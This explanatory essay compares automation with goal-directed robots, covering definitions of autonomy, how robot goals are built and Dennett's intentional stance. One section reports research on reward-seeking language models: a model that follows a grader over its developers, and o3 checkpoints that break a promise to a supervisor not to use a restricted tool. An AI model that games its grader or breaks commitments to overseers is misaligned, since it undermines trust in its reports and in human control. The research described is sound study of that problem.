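# How interacting with an intelligent robot differs from interacting with automation, and what the difference means for social acceptance

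## What separates automation from a robot that acts on goals?

Human–robot interaction, the study of how people use, work with and live beside robots, took much of its theory from older research on automation, such as autopilots, control rooms and factory lines. Automated machines of this kind do one job under conditions set by their designers. With many newer robots, a person specifies an outcome, such as a delivered parcel or a clean floor, and the robot selects the actions. Researchers disagree about whether this changes anything basic for the people around the machine, and part of the disagreement is about definitions.

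Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, compare an autopilot with an autonomous drone that replaces a pilot's wingman (the colleague who flies alongside for mutual protection) on a dangerous mission. The pilot's life might depend on either machine. The autopilot makes sophisticated stability decisions under difficult conditions, yet the pilot treats it as part of the plane's controls and sets a heading much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift. The same pilot would probably recoil from flying with the drone. The pilot can easily check what an autopilot does, but flying with the drone means giving up control in the belief that it will "have his back". The pilot then has to worry about whether the drone will help when needed and whether it registers the same threats.

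Lyons and colleagues conclude from this that the two interactions involve "separate modes of human behavior". People rely on the autopilot as they rely on any tool, while close cooperation with the wingman draws on social habits that evolved as human groups foraged and fought together. In their view, the difference is real and qualitative. However, they present the pilot's recoil as a likely reaction, not a measured one, so the example explains the claim better than it supports it.

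### The terms

Automation is technology that performs a defined function under conditions its designer or operator fixed in advance. An ordinary dishwasher runs its programme whether the plates are dirty or clean. A robot's autonomy is its capacity to sense, plan and act towards a goal without step-by-step human control, including in situations nobody specified beforehand. A delivery robot shows some autonomy when it meets a dug-up pavement and takes another street. *A survey of ontology-enabled processes for dependable robot autonomy* (2024) repeats a similar definition of autonomy by Beer, Fisk and Rogers, in which the goal may come from people or from the robot itself.

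An agent is a system that selects its actions to bring about some outcome. A chess program is an agent because it picks each move for its effect on the game. An agent's goal is the outcome its behaviour serves to bring about, such as checkmate, whether people wrote that goal in or training produced it. Intent is narrower and means the goal and next steps that a robot is pursuing now, or that an onlooker thinks it is pursuing. If a robot rolls up to a dinner table with an empty tray, the guests will suppose, perhaps wrongly, that it intends to clear the plates.

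*An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) treats intelligence as the ability to find the behaviour most likely to achieve a goal in changing and uncertain conditions. A robot's intelligence limits how much autonomy it can achieve on a given task, but an intelligent machine, such as a chess program that only suggests moves, may have very little autonomy.

Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions in the expectation of a good outcome. A parent who lets a robot carry hot soup past a toddler trusts it in this sense. Roboticists have not agreed on this definition, and *On Robot Acceptance and Trust* (2023), a position paper, argues that they probably can't, because individuals understand the word so differently. Social acceptance, in the broad sense, is people's willingness to have robots in their homes, workplaces and public spaces. *Systematic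 analysis of requirements for socially acceptable service robots* (2024) uses a narrower sense, in which a single user accepts a robot socially when its company and conversation feel comfortable. A robot may be accepted in one sense but not the other, as when a shopkeeper likes a delivery robot that everyone else on the street wants off the pavement.

### A lift, a welding arm and a robot told to "tidy up"

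*Autonomous Systems*, a page by the vendor AOS Group, describes a lift as having fixed choice points. If something breaks the light beam across the doorway, the door stays open, and if someone presses 3, the lift goes to the third floor. It will stop for one person who could have taken the stairs while ten others wait at ground level. AOS Group suggests that people put up with this without asking for an explanation because a lift is simple enough to understand at a glance.

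An industrial welding arm is far more precise but belongs in the same class. Murphy (2019), in *Automation and Autonomy*, a set of teaching slides for a robotics textbook, explains that engineers fix the workspace and present every part in the correct position, so the arm has little need to sense anything. Murphy calls this a closed world, where the model contains everything relevant and there are no surprises. The opposite case is a robot on Mars, whose designers could only estimate the terrain and which cannot wait for instructions from Earth.

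Telling a household robot to "tidy up" gives it an outcome and leaves out nearly everything else. The robot has to tell a mug from a toy, work out that the mug belongs in the kitchen, plan a route round the dog, and revise the plan when someone puts down another mug. It may also have to decide what counts as tidy, since one member of the family may see a half-built tower of blocks as clutter and another as an afternoon's work. The owner of a lift needs to know only whether it works, but the owner of this robot also needs to know what it is trying to do.

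A robot that follows orders can still count as autonomous under some definitions. The systematic review *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (2025) classes a robot as fully autonomous even where people set it tasks such as fetching food or cleaning, provided the robot handles every action itself. Lum (2023), in *Human-Animal Teaming as a Model for Human-AI-Robot Teaming*, applies a stricter standard, in which autonomous teammates set their own goals. These standards match the distinction in *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* (2022) between self-sufficiency, the capability to do a task without outside help, and self-directedness, the capability to choose one's own goals. The tidying robot has considerable self-sufficiency, but how self-directed it is depends on whether subgoals count and how the robot acquired its goal.

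### Testing the boundary

Writers have proposed at least five criteria for distinguishing autonomy from automation, but none of them classifies a thermostat, an autopilot and a household robot quite as one would expect.

| Proposed mark | Thermostat | Autopilot | Household robot told to "tidy up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from a context fixed in advance | None: one room, one temperature | Little: a set range of flight conditions | Considerable: the objects and their places change daily |
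| Adaptation | Switches the heating as the room cools | Corrects constantly for wind | Changes its plan as well as its movements |
| Learning | None in the basic model; some models learn a household's schedule | None in the conventional kind | Varies: some robots learn only before they leave the factory |
| Authority to direct its own actions | On and off | How to hold the heading that the pilot sets | Which objects, in what order, by which route |
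| Non-determinism | No, apart from faults | Not by design | Often, at least in the eyes of the owner |

Adaptation is the least useful of the first four for telling a robot that acts on goals from automation, because almost any machine with feedback adapts. Lyons and colleagues describe a class of adaptive automation that detects a change in its operator, such as a rising workload, and responds in a preset way. It is still automation because people chose both the threshold that triggers the response and the response itself.

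Learning does not separate automation from a robot that acts on goals. A thermostat that learns when the family gets up still has no aims, and a household robot whose software has not changed since it left the factory can still cope with a room it has never been in. The robot's ability to handle unfamiliar situations is what matters to the people in that room, and learning is one way to achieve it. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, likewise count some purely rule-based systems as autonomous.

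Taddeo and Blanchard distinguish an autonomous system by its ability to change its internal states, and therefore its behaviour, without the direct intervention of another agent. A landmine, by contrast, only reacts, exploding when someone steps on it. Unlike most of the alternatives, this test gives a yes-or-no answer, but it may set the bar too low. A thermostat with a built-in clock turns itself down at eleven every night with no prompting from outside, so read literally, the test counts it as autonomous. Taddeo and Blanchard would presumably point to their further requirement that the system pursue a goal in a changing environment, but then that requirement excludes the thermostat, rather than the test of changing internal states.

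Autonomy can also be defined by authority. The Defense Science Board (2016), which advises the US Department of Defense, describes autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an entity that may act within specific boundaries. An autonomous system composes and selects courses of action to reach goals, whereas an automated one follows prescriptive rules that permit no deviation. Greenberg and Marble (2023) argue in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* that autonomy is a privilege people grant a machine after testing and experience, so it belongs to their relationship and is not a property of the machine. This seems partly right, since an owner who tells the tidying robot to stay out of the study reduces its authority without changing its software. But authority has to be matched by capability, because granting it would be pointless if the robot could not act on it, just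 as it would be pointless to give a dishwasher the same latitude.

The remaining test, whether the context is fixed, works best, but it has one complication. Lyons and colleagues discuss an Air Force system in which software agents help one operator direct several unmanned vehicles. They count it as automation when the agents respond automatically to an event that people foresaw and agreed on, and as autonomy when the same agents respond to a novel demand in a way nobody knew in advance. The test is therefore easier to apply to episodes than to whole machines. For example, a household robot is not very different from a dishwasher while it makes its usual round of the kitchen floor.

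### Why non-determinism is a poor test

Some authors define autonomy by non-determinism. Lum, following Brill and colleagues, writes that automation always produces the same outcome from the same inputs, while autonomous systems do not. NATO's glossary, which Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce, distinguishes automated systems, which produce predictable outcomes, from autonomous systems, which follow a "potentially unpredictable" course of action. Lyons and colleagues argue instead that all machines are deterministic and algorithmic, so the distinction between automation and autonomy "lies in the eye of the human beholder".

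These papers use one word for different things. If it is read literally, as different outputs from the same inputs, the criterion doesn't separate automation from robots that act on goals. A music player on shuffle is unpredictable by design but has no goal. A route planner with no random step returns the same route from the same map every time, yet a robot that runs on it can still sense, plan and act towards a goal. The test would also be hard to apply in a home, where the light, the furniture and the people are never in exactly the same state twice. The blanket claim that machines are deterministic is also questionable, since sensors are noisy, wheels slip, and some robot software makes random choices on purpose.

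Murphy uses "non-deterministic" more loosely, to mean too complex to model deterministically. Whether a system fits that definition depends as much on the modeller as on the machine. An engineer who can see the robot's plan, for example, may foresee a turn that startles a visitor. Bächle (2023), in *The age of machine autonomy*, observes that "autonomous" has become a common label for computer systems that operate in unforeseeable ways, which suggests that popular usage reflects the visitor's perspective.

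Under a 2018 British definition, also collected by Taddeo and Blanchard, an autonomous aircraft's overall activity should be predictable even where its individual actions are not. Similarly, the owner of the tidying robot can be fairly sure that the toys will end up in the box without knowing which one the robot will pick up first. The unpredictability criterion is probably sound where it concerns preparation. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviews how researchers use the word "autonomy" and separates six forms, one of which, "non-deterministic autonomy", it ties to human involvement before the robot runs. On that reading, the criterion concerns how much people settled beforehand, which makes it the same as the fixed-context test.

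### Autonomy, interdependence and human-likeness

The wingman differs from the autopilot in more than autonomy. Lyons and colleagues use three dimensions for comparing machines: autonomy, interdependence (how much person and machine need each other's actions to get the job done) and perceived human-likeness.

The wingman is high on autonomy, interdependence and human-likeness. Paro, a companion robot shaped like a baby seal, is high on human-likeness, which here means the power to draw social responses from people, but low on the other two. A warehouse cart that chooses goals, plans where to put stock and steers round the staff may be highly autonomous but has no apparent social relationship with anyone. Robots in a manufacturing cell that keep exchanging workpieces with a person are high on interdependence and moderately high on autonomy, and Lyons and colleagues expect the work to go well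 without anyone attributing human qualities to them.

A robot's autonomy can change while its appearance stays the same. *Externalising moods and psychological states in a cloud based system* (2016) describes four settings for Pleo, a robot pet used with children in hospital. At one extreme, Pleo acts on internal states that nobody can observe, and at the other, an adult controls its every movement remotely.

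This weakens the pilot's recoil as evidence. The drone is more autonomous than the autopilot, but it is also more interdependent with the pilot, and pilots are more inclined to treat it socially. They also have decades of experience with autopilots and very little with robot wingmen. Any of these differences could produce the unease. Lyons and colleagues hypothesize that where autonomy and interdependence are both high, people must see humanness in the machine and believe it has their interests in mind (benevolence), or they will keep monitoring and second-guessing it. If that is right, the warehouse cart should cause little of this trouble however autonomous it becomes, as long as nobody has to work closely with it. Lyons and colleagues also warn against applying conclusions from their largely military material to other settings, so the hypothesis may not hold for a robot in a kitchen.

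### Three positions

Some researchers hold that automation and robots that act on goals differ in kind. Lyons and colleagues write of separate modes of behaviour, and de Visser, Pak and Shaw (2018) urge practitioners to treat the relationship between people and autonomous technology as like one between two humans, no longer as one between a human and a tool. If they are right, some things that hardly matter to people when they deal with automation should matter when they deal with a robot. The robot's apparent motives are the obvious candidate.

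Others see a difference of degree. In *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014) arrange robots on levels from remote control to full autonomy. A UN expert group on autonomous weapons called autonomy a spectrum whose meaning shifts as technology advances. *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* (2019) expects trust in automation to become more like trust in a person as the automation becomes more intelligent. There may well be several scales rather than one, since *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026) warns that a single autonomy label for a hospital robot can hide who sets its goals and who can override it. If the difference is one of degree, people's reactions should shift gradually, and the same factors should affect them at every level of autonomy. A sharp threshold would count against this view, but a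 threshold with degrees above it, which is roughly what Taddeo and Blanchard propose, would be consistent with both sides.

Finally, the difference may lie mainly in how people perceive the machine. Lyons and colleagues also say this, in the passage about the human beholder, but do not quite reconcile it with their claim that the difference is qualitative and real. The two claims are compatible if perception switches people from one mode of behaviour to the other. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* notes that a robot's perceived intelligence can differ drastically from its actual intelligence, so perception alone could explain the change in behaviour. This position is the easiest to test by experiment. If it is right, changing only the machine's looks or what people hear about it should change their behaviour, while a real gain in autonomy that nobody notices should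 not.

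## In what sense can a robot's goals be its own?

People's impressions of a robot reveal little about how its goal works. Two robots can bring the same cup from the same kitchen, though one repeats a fixed movement and the other works out where the cup is and how to reach it. Engineers can build a robot for this job in at least five ways, and the goal takes a different form in each.

### Five ways to fetch a cup

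Suppose someone at a table wants a robot to fetch the blue cup that usually stands to the left of the kitchen sink. The simplest robot follows a script: drive forward two metres, turn left, extend the arm, close the gripper, return. The engineer who wrote the script wanted the cup on the table, but nothing in the robot represents that outcome, and the robot makes no decisions about the job. If someone has moved the cup to the draining board, the robot closes its gripper on air, or on whatever now stands by the sink, and then finishes the script.

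A planning robot receives a description of the outcome instead. Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference with one navigation robot that gets a list of moves, such as "forward 1m" and "turn left", and another that is told only to navigate to a goal. For the cup, an engineer or user enters a goal state, "blue cup on table", and a penalty, such as one point per second plus extra points for passing close to anything fragile. The software then searches its model of the kitchen for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal state with the lowest penalty. It may have the robot push a saucepan aside, even though nobody specified that step. When the cameras find the cup on the draining board, the software updates the model and searches again. The goal is a few lines of data that anyone with access can read and change. The weak point is the model, because a robot whose model doesn't include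 cupboards can't plan to open one and look inside.

In reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a rule that scores the robot's attempts, often in a simulated kitchen, and a training program adjusts the robot's controller to make high-scoring movements more likely. The scoring rule expresses the engineer's goal, but the robot normally doesn't use it after training. It uses only the controller, typically a neural network that converts camera images into motor commands. The controller selects every movement, but it has no entry for "cup on table". If the cup stood in many different places during training, the robot will probably find it on the draining board, but if the cup always stood by the sink, the robot may go there and grasp at nothing, much like the scripted robot.

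A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, and produces movements. Many of these models are trained on demonstrations, in which people steer a robot through a task, and learn to reproduce those movements in similar scenes. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a typical system into a perception module, a "brain" that combines the inputs and plans, and an action module that sends the motor commands. It locates the task's objective in the language instruction, but for a model that learned from demonstrations, the instruction seems to give only part of the objective. The instruction "bring me the blue cup" specifies the outcome, while the demonstrators have settled, perhaps without thinking about it, how level a full cup should stay and how close to a person's hand it must be to count as delivered.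 The robot selects its own movements within those habits. It can often recognise the cup in a new place, but it may fail if reaching the cup takes a movement unlike any in the demonstrations, such as lifting it out from behind a row of bottles.

Finally, a language model can do the planning and leave the movements to other software. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains how developers declare skills as tools, which this Google model then calls as the task requires. A skill may be a navigation function or a whole vision-language-action model. In the demonstration, Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, fetches a popcorn snack when asked in ordinary language. The goal is written as text, partly in the developer's standing instructions and partly in the user's request. The steps may be text as well. In the previous generation, the planner gave the action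 model a natural-language instruction for each step (Google DeepMind, 2025). If the blue cup isn't by the sink, a robot of this kind can try the draining board and then the dishwasher, because the language model has learned where cups tend to end up. It can also fail in ways that the scripted robot cannot, for instance by bringing a blue mug instead.

### Rewards and broken glasses

The mathematics of reinforcement learning has four main ingredients. A state *s* describes the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the robot, the cup and everything on the counter. An action *a* is something the robot can do next. A reward function *R*(*s*, *a*) gives a number for taking that action in that state. A policy π is a rule that selects an action in every state, or gives each possible action a probability. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

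J(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)]

E means the average over everything that chance affects, such as a slipping wheel or a cup in an unusual place, and T is the last step of the attempt. Many versions of the formula give later rewards less weight. The designer's wishes enter the formula only through R, so anything the designer cares about but leaves out of R does not affect which policy scores highest.

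Suppose the designer awards 10 points when the cup reaches the table and deducts 0.2 points for every second the robot moves. Several glasses stand between the robot and the cup. The robot can reach around them, or it can sweep its arm straight through them, which is faster but knocks the cup over one time in ten.

| Behaviour | Time moving | Chance that the cup arrives | Glasses broken, on average | Expected reward |
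|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach round the glasses | 30 seconds | 100% | 0 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Sweep through the glasses | 10 seconds | 90% | 2 | 9 − 2 = 7 |
| Stay still | 0 seconds | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The best policy by this measure breaks two glasses per cup. The designer would not want this, but the reward does not include breakages. Adding a penalty for them makes the careful policy best only if the penalty exceeds 1.5 points per glass. At 1 point, sweeping through the glasses still earns 5, while reaching round them earns 4. Suppose the designer sets the penalty at 5, then finds the robot too slow and doubles the time penalty to 0.4 points a second. Reaching round the glasses now earns 10 − 12 = −2, and sweeping through them earns 9 − 4 − 10 = −5, so the best policy is to stay still and earn 0.

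Nobody asked the robot to break the glasses or to stay still, but it would be odd to call either behaviour the robot's own idea, because both serve the designer's reward exactly as written. A planner will also break the glasses if its objective function leaves them out.

### Choosing steps and keeping to the goal

Calling a robot's goal "its own" can mean that the robot chose its subgoals, which current robots clearly do, or that it keeps pursuing the goal as conditions change, which they do unreliably. It can also mean that the robot learned a goal different from the one its designers specified. A fourth meaning is that the robot originated its final goal, and current robots show no sign of doing so.

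*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model that observes the room, works out the steps that a user's instruction requires, has an action model carry them out and tracks progress until the job is finished. Sequences can last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. In one example, a user asks a humanoid robot to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf, and the robot walks to a table, picks up the can, steps over to the shelves and places it in the bin. The user did not mention the table. Reaching it was a subgoal that the robot worked out itself, and it is the robot's own in the limited sense that a courier's choice of street is the courier's own. The subgoal matters only as long as it serves the instruction. If the can had already been in the bin, the robot would have had no reason to go to the table.

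This ability is spreading beyond one company's robots. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 86 studies of robots that use language models and finds a shift from rigid, task-specific pipelines towards more adaptive behaviour, although it describes the research as largely exploratory.

Kim and colleagues use the term "intentional autonomy" for a robot's goal-oriented involvement in its own behaviour. They require the robot to have some internal representation of the goal, so that it does not reach the goal by accident. A robot that wanders round a building at random may need no human control and still have no goal in this sense. One way to tell the difference is to interfere, for example by moving a cup the robot is fetching, blocking the doorway or standing in front of it for a minute. A robot with a goal should find another way to the same outcome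 or pick up where it left off.

Hansen and Xu report behaviour of this kind. Their system halts a humanoid when a person comes near and resumes once the area is clear, and it can retry a failed step without restarting the whole task. But a robot can hold to a goal only if it can tell how far it has got. The model was 57.4% accurate at sorting video frames into five levels of task completion. That beat competing models, but a robot that often misjudges its progress may abandon a half-tied rubbish bag or go on tightening a light bulb that is already tight. The model was 91.3% accurate at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee.

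Unfamiliar surroundings are a harder test. Market Business News reported in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) that the company Figure tried its humanoids in 30 homes that were new to them, on jobs such as tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. With the company's Helix 2.5 model, the robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials. A version without Figure's dataset of human behaviour did so in 9%. The tasks, task-specific data and other training conditions were the same for both versions, so the difference came from what the model had learned about how people behave. The 44% of trials that failed do not show how often a robot lost track of its goal, because a robot can also fail to fold a towel through clumsiness.

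### Learning a different goal

A designer can write the right reward and still get a robot with the wrong goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known case in which a software agent earned its reward by collecting a coin. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. The agent's behaviour looked correct as long as the coin stayed in place. The kitchen robot that always goes to the sink, wherever the cup is, has the same fault. Unlike the robot that breaks glasses, it does not pursue the reward.

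Højmark and colleagues looked for a less obvious mismatch in language models, not in robots. Much of the training of these models now uses a grader, an automated process that scores their answers. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which the researchers call reward-seeking. The two produce identical behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. In one case where they differed, a user asked a model for a random odd number, a stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model returned 4.

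To measure the tendency, the researchers tested whether changing what a model had learned about its grader changed its behaviour. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain behaviour and an opposing party, such as the developer, that wants the reverse. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. They then subtracted the second copy's rate of the behaviour from the first copy's. A large positive difference means that the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the other party's. The researchers avoided stating the grader's preference in a prompt, because a capable model may recognise such a statement as a test.

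*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it then needed to finish the job. In about 300 trials per condition, an early version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

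The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it saw any documents. Its behaviour changed mainly when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, so it could behave honestly but mostly did so when honesty appeared to be rewarded. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate of broken promises, perhaps because they all discussed honesty at length, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone. Two further checks support the method. In choices of coding style, the models' preference for the grader over other parties grew during training, while their preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little, so the late version had not simply become more suggestible. The researchers also trained three models to please a known party (users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership), and on short programming tasks the method identified the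 right party each time.

A model that pursues the grader's approval has learned what training rewarded, but not what its developers wanted. Whether it departs from the "specified" goal therefore depends on which of the two counts as the specification. The study also leaves open whether such a model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, since its definition of reward-seeking covers both.

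Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested. The question is reasonable to ask of robots too, because some use planners from the same broad family. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), for example, describes its reasoning model as based on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. But neither this similarity nor a robot's success rate can answer the question. A kitchen robot that delivers the cup in every test may have learned to get the cup onto the table, or to make its camera register a cup there. These goals would lead to different behaviour only in odd circumstances, such as when someone leaves a photograph of the cup in front of the camera. If engineers with full access to the training can miss a difference like this, the people who share a kitchen with the robot will find it even harder to notice.

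### Originating a goal

None of these robots set its own final goal. A person asked for the watering can and the popcorn, and Figure chose the household tasks. In the terms of *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making*, the robots are gaining self-sufficiency but have little or no self-directedness.

Robotics researchers have paid little attention to this distinction. Kim and colleagues found 235 papers that stated or implied a definition of robot autonomy. In 178 of them, autonomy meant that a human operator did little or nothing while the robot ran, and in only three did it concern the robot's own orientation towards a goal. The definition by Beer, Fisk and Rogers allows for goals that the robot created, but as quoted in *Robocalypse?* (Stapels and Eyssel, 2021), the goal is "task-specific", so a robot can satisfy the definition without having any ambitions. For example, a robot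 that opens a cupboard because the cup might be inside has created a task-specific goal, but that goal is only a subgoal of the task.

A description can easily make a robot's goals sound more like its own than they are, as Stapels and Eyssel's experiment shows. Participants read that VIVA, a companion robot then in development, had "its own needs". One group was told that it drove to its charging station on demand, and the other that it did so at its own discretion. The robot needs to charge in the sense that it stops working otherwise, but its owner also wants it charged, and its makers presumably built in the behaviour for that reason. If it sets off unprompted, it decides when to act on a goal that it did not originate. Much the same would be true of a kitchen robot that fetched a cup when it noticed its owner waking up, before anyone asked, if its developers had trained it to be helpful.

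### The designer's purpose at one remove

A sceptic may say that every goal a machine could have comes from people, who wrote the script, the goal state or the reward, or chose the demonstrations. The international standard's definition of a robot, which Wang and colleagues quote, begins with the words "programmed actuated mechanism". On this view, a robot that searches for the cup has no more of a goal than a mousetrap has, and both just carry out a person's purpose when the person isn't there. The sceptic would say the same of the agent that ran to the right, because its goal is an accident of the training that its designers set up.

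The definition in Franklin and Graesser's *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996) avoids this conclusion. It says an autonomous agent is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", in a way that affects what it will sense later. The agenda may consist of drives that evolved, as in animals, or of goals that another agent designed in. So the origin of an agenda doesn't determine whose it is now. If the engineer who entered "blue cup on table" later changes their mind but doesn't update the robot, it keeps looking for the cup. If a colleague then replaces "blue cup" with "red bowl", the robot brings the bowl, whatever the engineer wants. The robot's behaviour follows the goal it currently contains, and the engineer's purpose affects that behaviour only when someone enters it into the robot.

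The objection would also imply that people's goals are not their own. Kim and colleagues mention Nietzsche's demand that an autonomous person be the cause of themselves, which arguably nobody can meet, since every event has earlier causes. People get hunger from evolution and many of their tastes from their parents, yet few would deny that the hunger and tastes are theirs. Kim and colleagues use the comparison of a grounded child, who keeps some autonomy despite the restriction. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because the parents limit what the child can do but did not design the child's wish to go out. A child whose parents brought them up to love football would be a closer match.

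However, a machine needs very little to have an agenda under Franklin and Graesser's definition. They accept that a thermostat qualifies but a payroll program does not, because the program's output normally has no effect on what it senses later and it stops after each run. By this standard, the scripted robot fails if it has no sensors, and the other four cup-fetching robots pass along with the thermostat. Franklin and Graesser also say that every agent is goal-oriented, meaning that it does not simply act in response to the environment, which is hard to reconcile with counting a thermostat as an agent. They admit that their category is probably too large to be useful without further requirements. Their reply therefore shows that a machine's goal can govern its behaviour, but not that the machine owns the goal in the way a person owns an ambition.

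Philosophers have proposed a stricter requirement for people. On the hierarchical account that Kim and colleagues describe, a person is autonomous if they can endorse or reject their own desires, like someone who wants another slice of cake and also wants to stop wanting it. A planner cannot do this, because it searches for ways to reach its goal state and never evaluates the goal state itself. A language model might seem to come closer. Parada describes a test of whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe calls to the action model, and a robot that passed could refuse a step that its own plan had led to. But developers trained it to refuse, some of them following published rules for how models should behave, so the sceptic can object that the standards by which the robot judges its goals also came from other people. The same reply would apply, since people also learn from others which of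 their desires to resist.

Where a robot's goal came from matters a good deal for blame. If the robot sweeps the glasses off the counter, the designer who left them out of the reward bears some responsibility. The goal's origin matters less to the person standing at the counter, who needs to know what the robot will do next. That depends on the robot's current goal, whoever supplied it.

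## When do people treat a robot as having intentions?

The person at the counter normally can't look up the robot's goal, so they have to predict its next action from its movements. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three strategies for predicting the behavior of machines or anything else, and called them stances.

### One stop, described in three ways

Suppose the kitchen robot is carrying a cup to the table and stops when a child runs in front of it. Someone who takes the physical stance explains the stop by the laws of physics: the current to the motors falls, the brakes grip, and friction brings a machine of that weight to rest within a few centimetres. With enough measurements, they could in principle predict everything the robot does this way, but people in a kitchen don't have those measurements.

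A robot carrying a cup to a table stops in front of a child. Someone who takes the design stance explains this by what engineers built the robot to do. It has a distance sensor, and a rule stops its wheels whenever anything comes within half a metre. Someone who takes the intentional stance would say that the robot wants to get the cup to the table, sees that the child is in the way and doesn't want to hit anyone.

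All three descriptions fit the stop, but they lead people to expect different things afterwards. A person who knows the half-metre rule expects the robot to stop for a tea towel hanging off the oven door as well. A person who takes the intentional stance expects it to ignore the towel, and to go round the other side of the table if the child stays put. The first person will predict the robot's behaviour better if it runs a simple script with a safety sensor, but if it has a good planner, the second may predict it just as well without knowing that the sensor exists.

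*Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) quotes Dennett's method for predicting what a system will do. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. People move between stances easily. Marchesi and colleagues give the example of a smartphone owner who takes the design stance towards the beep of a new message, but asks the phone why it is so stupid when the voice assistant gets an answer wrong.

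People rarely need the intentional stance to predict what automation will do. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* (Schellen and Wykowska, 2019) uses an industrial machine as an example of the design stance, because the operator only needs to know which operation each button performs. A robot that picks its own route to the table is harder to predict this way, since its owner would need to know a good deal about its software.

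### Predicting without believing

People can take the intentional stance toward a robot without believing that it has a mind. Dennett counts anything as an intentional system if people can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. A chess player who thinks a program "wants to get its queen out early" can use that thought to predict its next few moves, whether or not the program wants anything. Schellen and Wykowska hold that social robots do not have beliefs and desires in the everyday sense, although programmers can make them act as if they did.

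People's words are a poor guide to what they believe about robots. Four people might each say of a kitchen robot, "It thinks the cup is on the draining board." A small child may mean this literally. The engineer who built the robot may mean that its model of the kitchen stores "draining board" as the cup's location, and would deny that the robot thinks. The child's father may be pretending the robot is a forgetful butler. A guest who has never considered whether machines have minds may find the sentence useful for guessing where the robot will go next. Only the child believes that the robot has a mind, and a fifth person could believe it too without ever saying so.

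Most researchers who run experiments on this subject use "attributing" mental states to robots loosely enough to cover both the guest and the child. Under a stricter definition, people attribute a belief to a robot only if they think the robot has it, so the guest attributes nothing. The stricter definition is clearer, but it makes attribution much harder to study because a questionnaire records which sentence someone chose, not what they meant by it.

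The line between a useful way of talking about a robot's beliefs and a literally true one may be less sharp than it seems. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel argues that facts about belief depend entirely on actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience, not on a system's deeper structure. If so, a robot that behaved in every relevant way as if it believed a cup was on the draining board would have gone a long way towards believing it. Whether it fully believed it would depend on how much conscious experience matters to belief, which people cannot determine by watching the robot.

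### Thirty-four scenes with iCub

To measure how readily people explain a robot's behaviour in mental terms, Marchesi and colleagues made 34 short picture stories about iCub, a humanoid robot about the size of a small child. Each story had three photographs of iCub grasping, pointing, looking or moving its head, either alone or with people. Its facial expression never changed. A slider beneath the photographs had a mechanical explanation of iCub's behaviour at one end and a mental explanation at the other, and it started in the middle. In an example that Schellen and Wykowska reproduce, iCub receives three coins and looks at them, either "because iCub thinks it deserves more" or "because iCub is counting".

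The researchers converted each answer to a score from 0, for a completely mechanical explanation, to 100, for a completely mental one. The 106 participants, all native Italian speakers aged 18 to 72, scored 40.73 on average, so they leaned somewhat towards mechanical explanations. However, this average is only about nine points below the middle of the scale, for a robot that most participants knew only from photographs. That is more informative than the result Marchesi and colleagues emphasise, that the average is significantly above 0, because no answer could fall below 0.

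Scores also varied widely around the average. The most mechanical scene scored 10.07 and the most mental one 78.16, with nine of the 34 above 50. People also disagreed about the same scene, with standard deviations of around 40 points for many scenes. Among the 89 participants who had no experience of robots, answers clustered towards the two ends of the slider, so a person with an average near 40 had usually explained some scenes by the robot's mechanism and others by its mind. Averaged over all the scenes, about 70% of these participants were on the mechanical side and 30% on the mental side.

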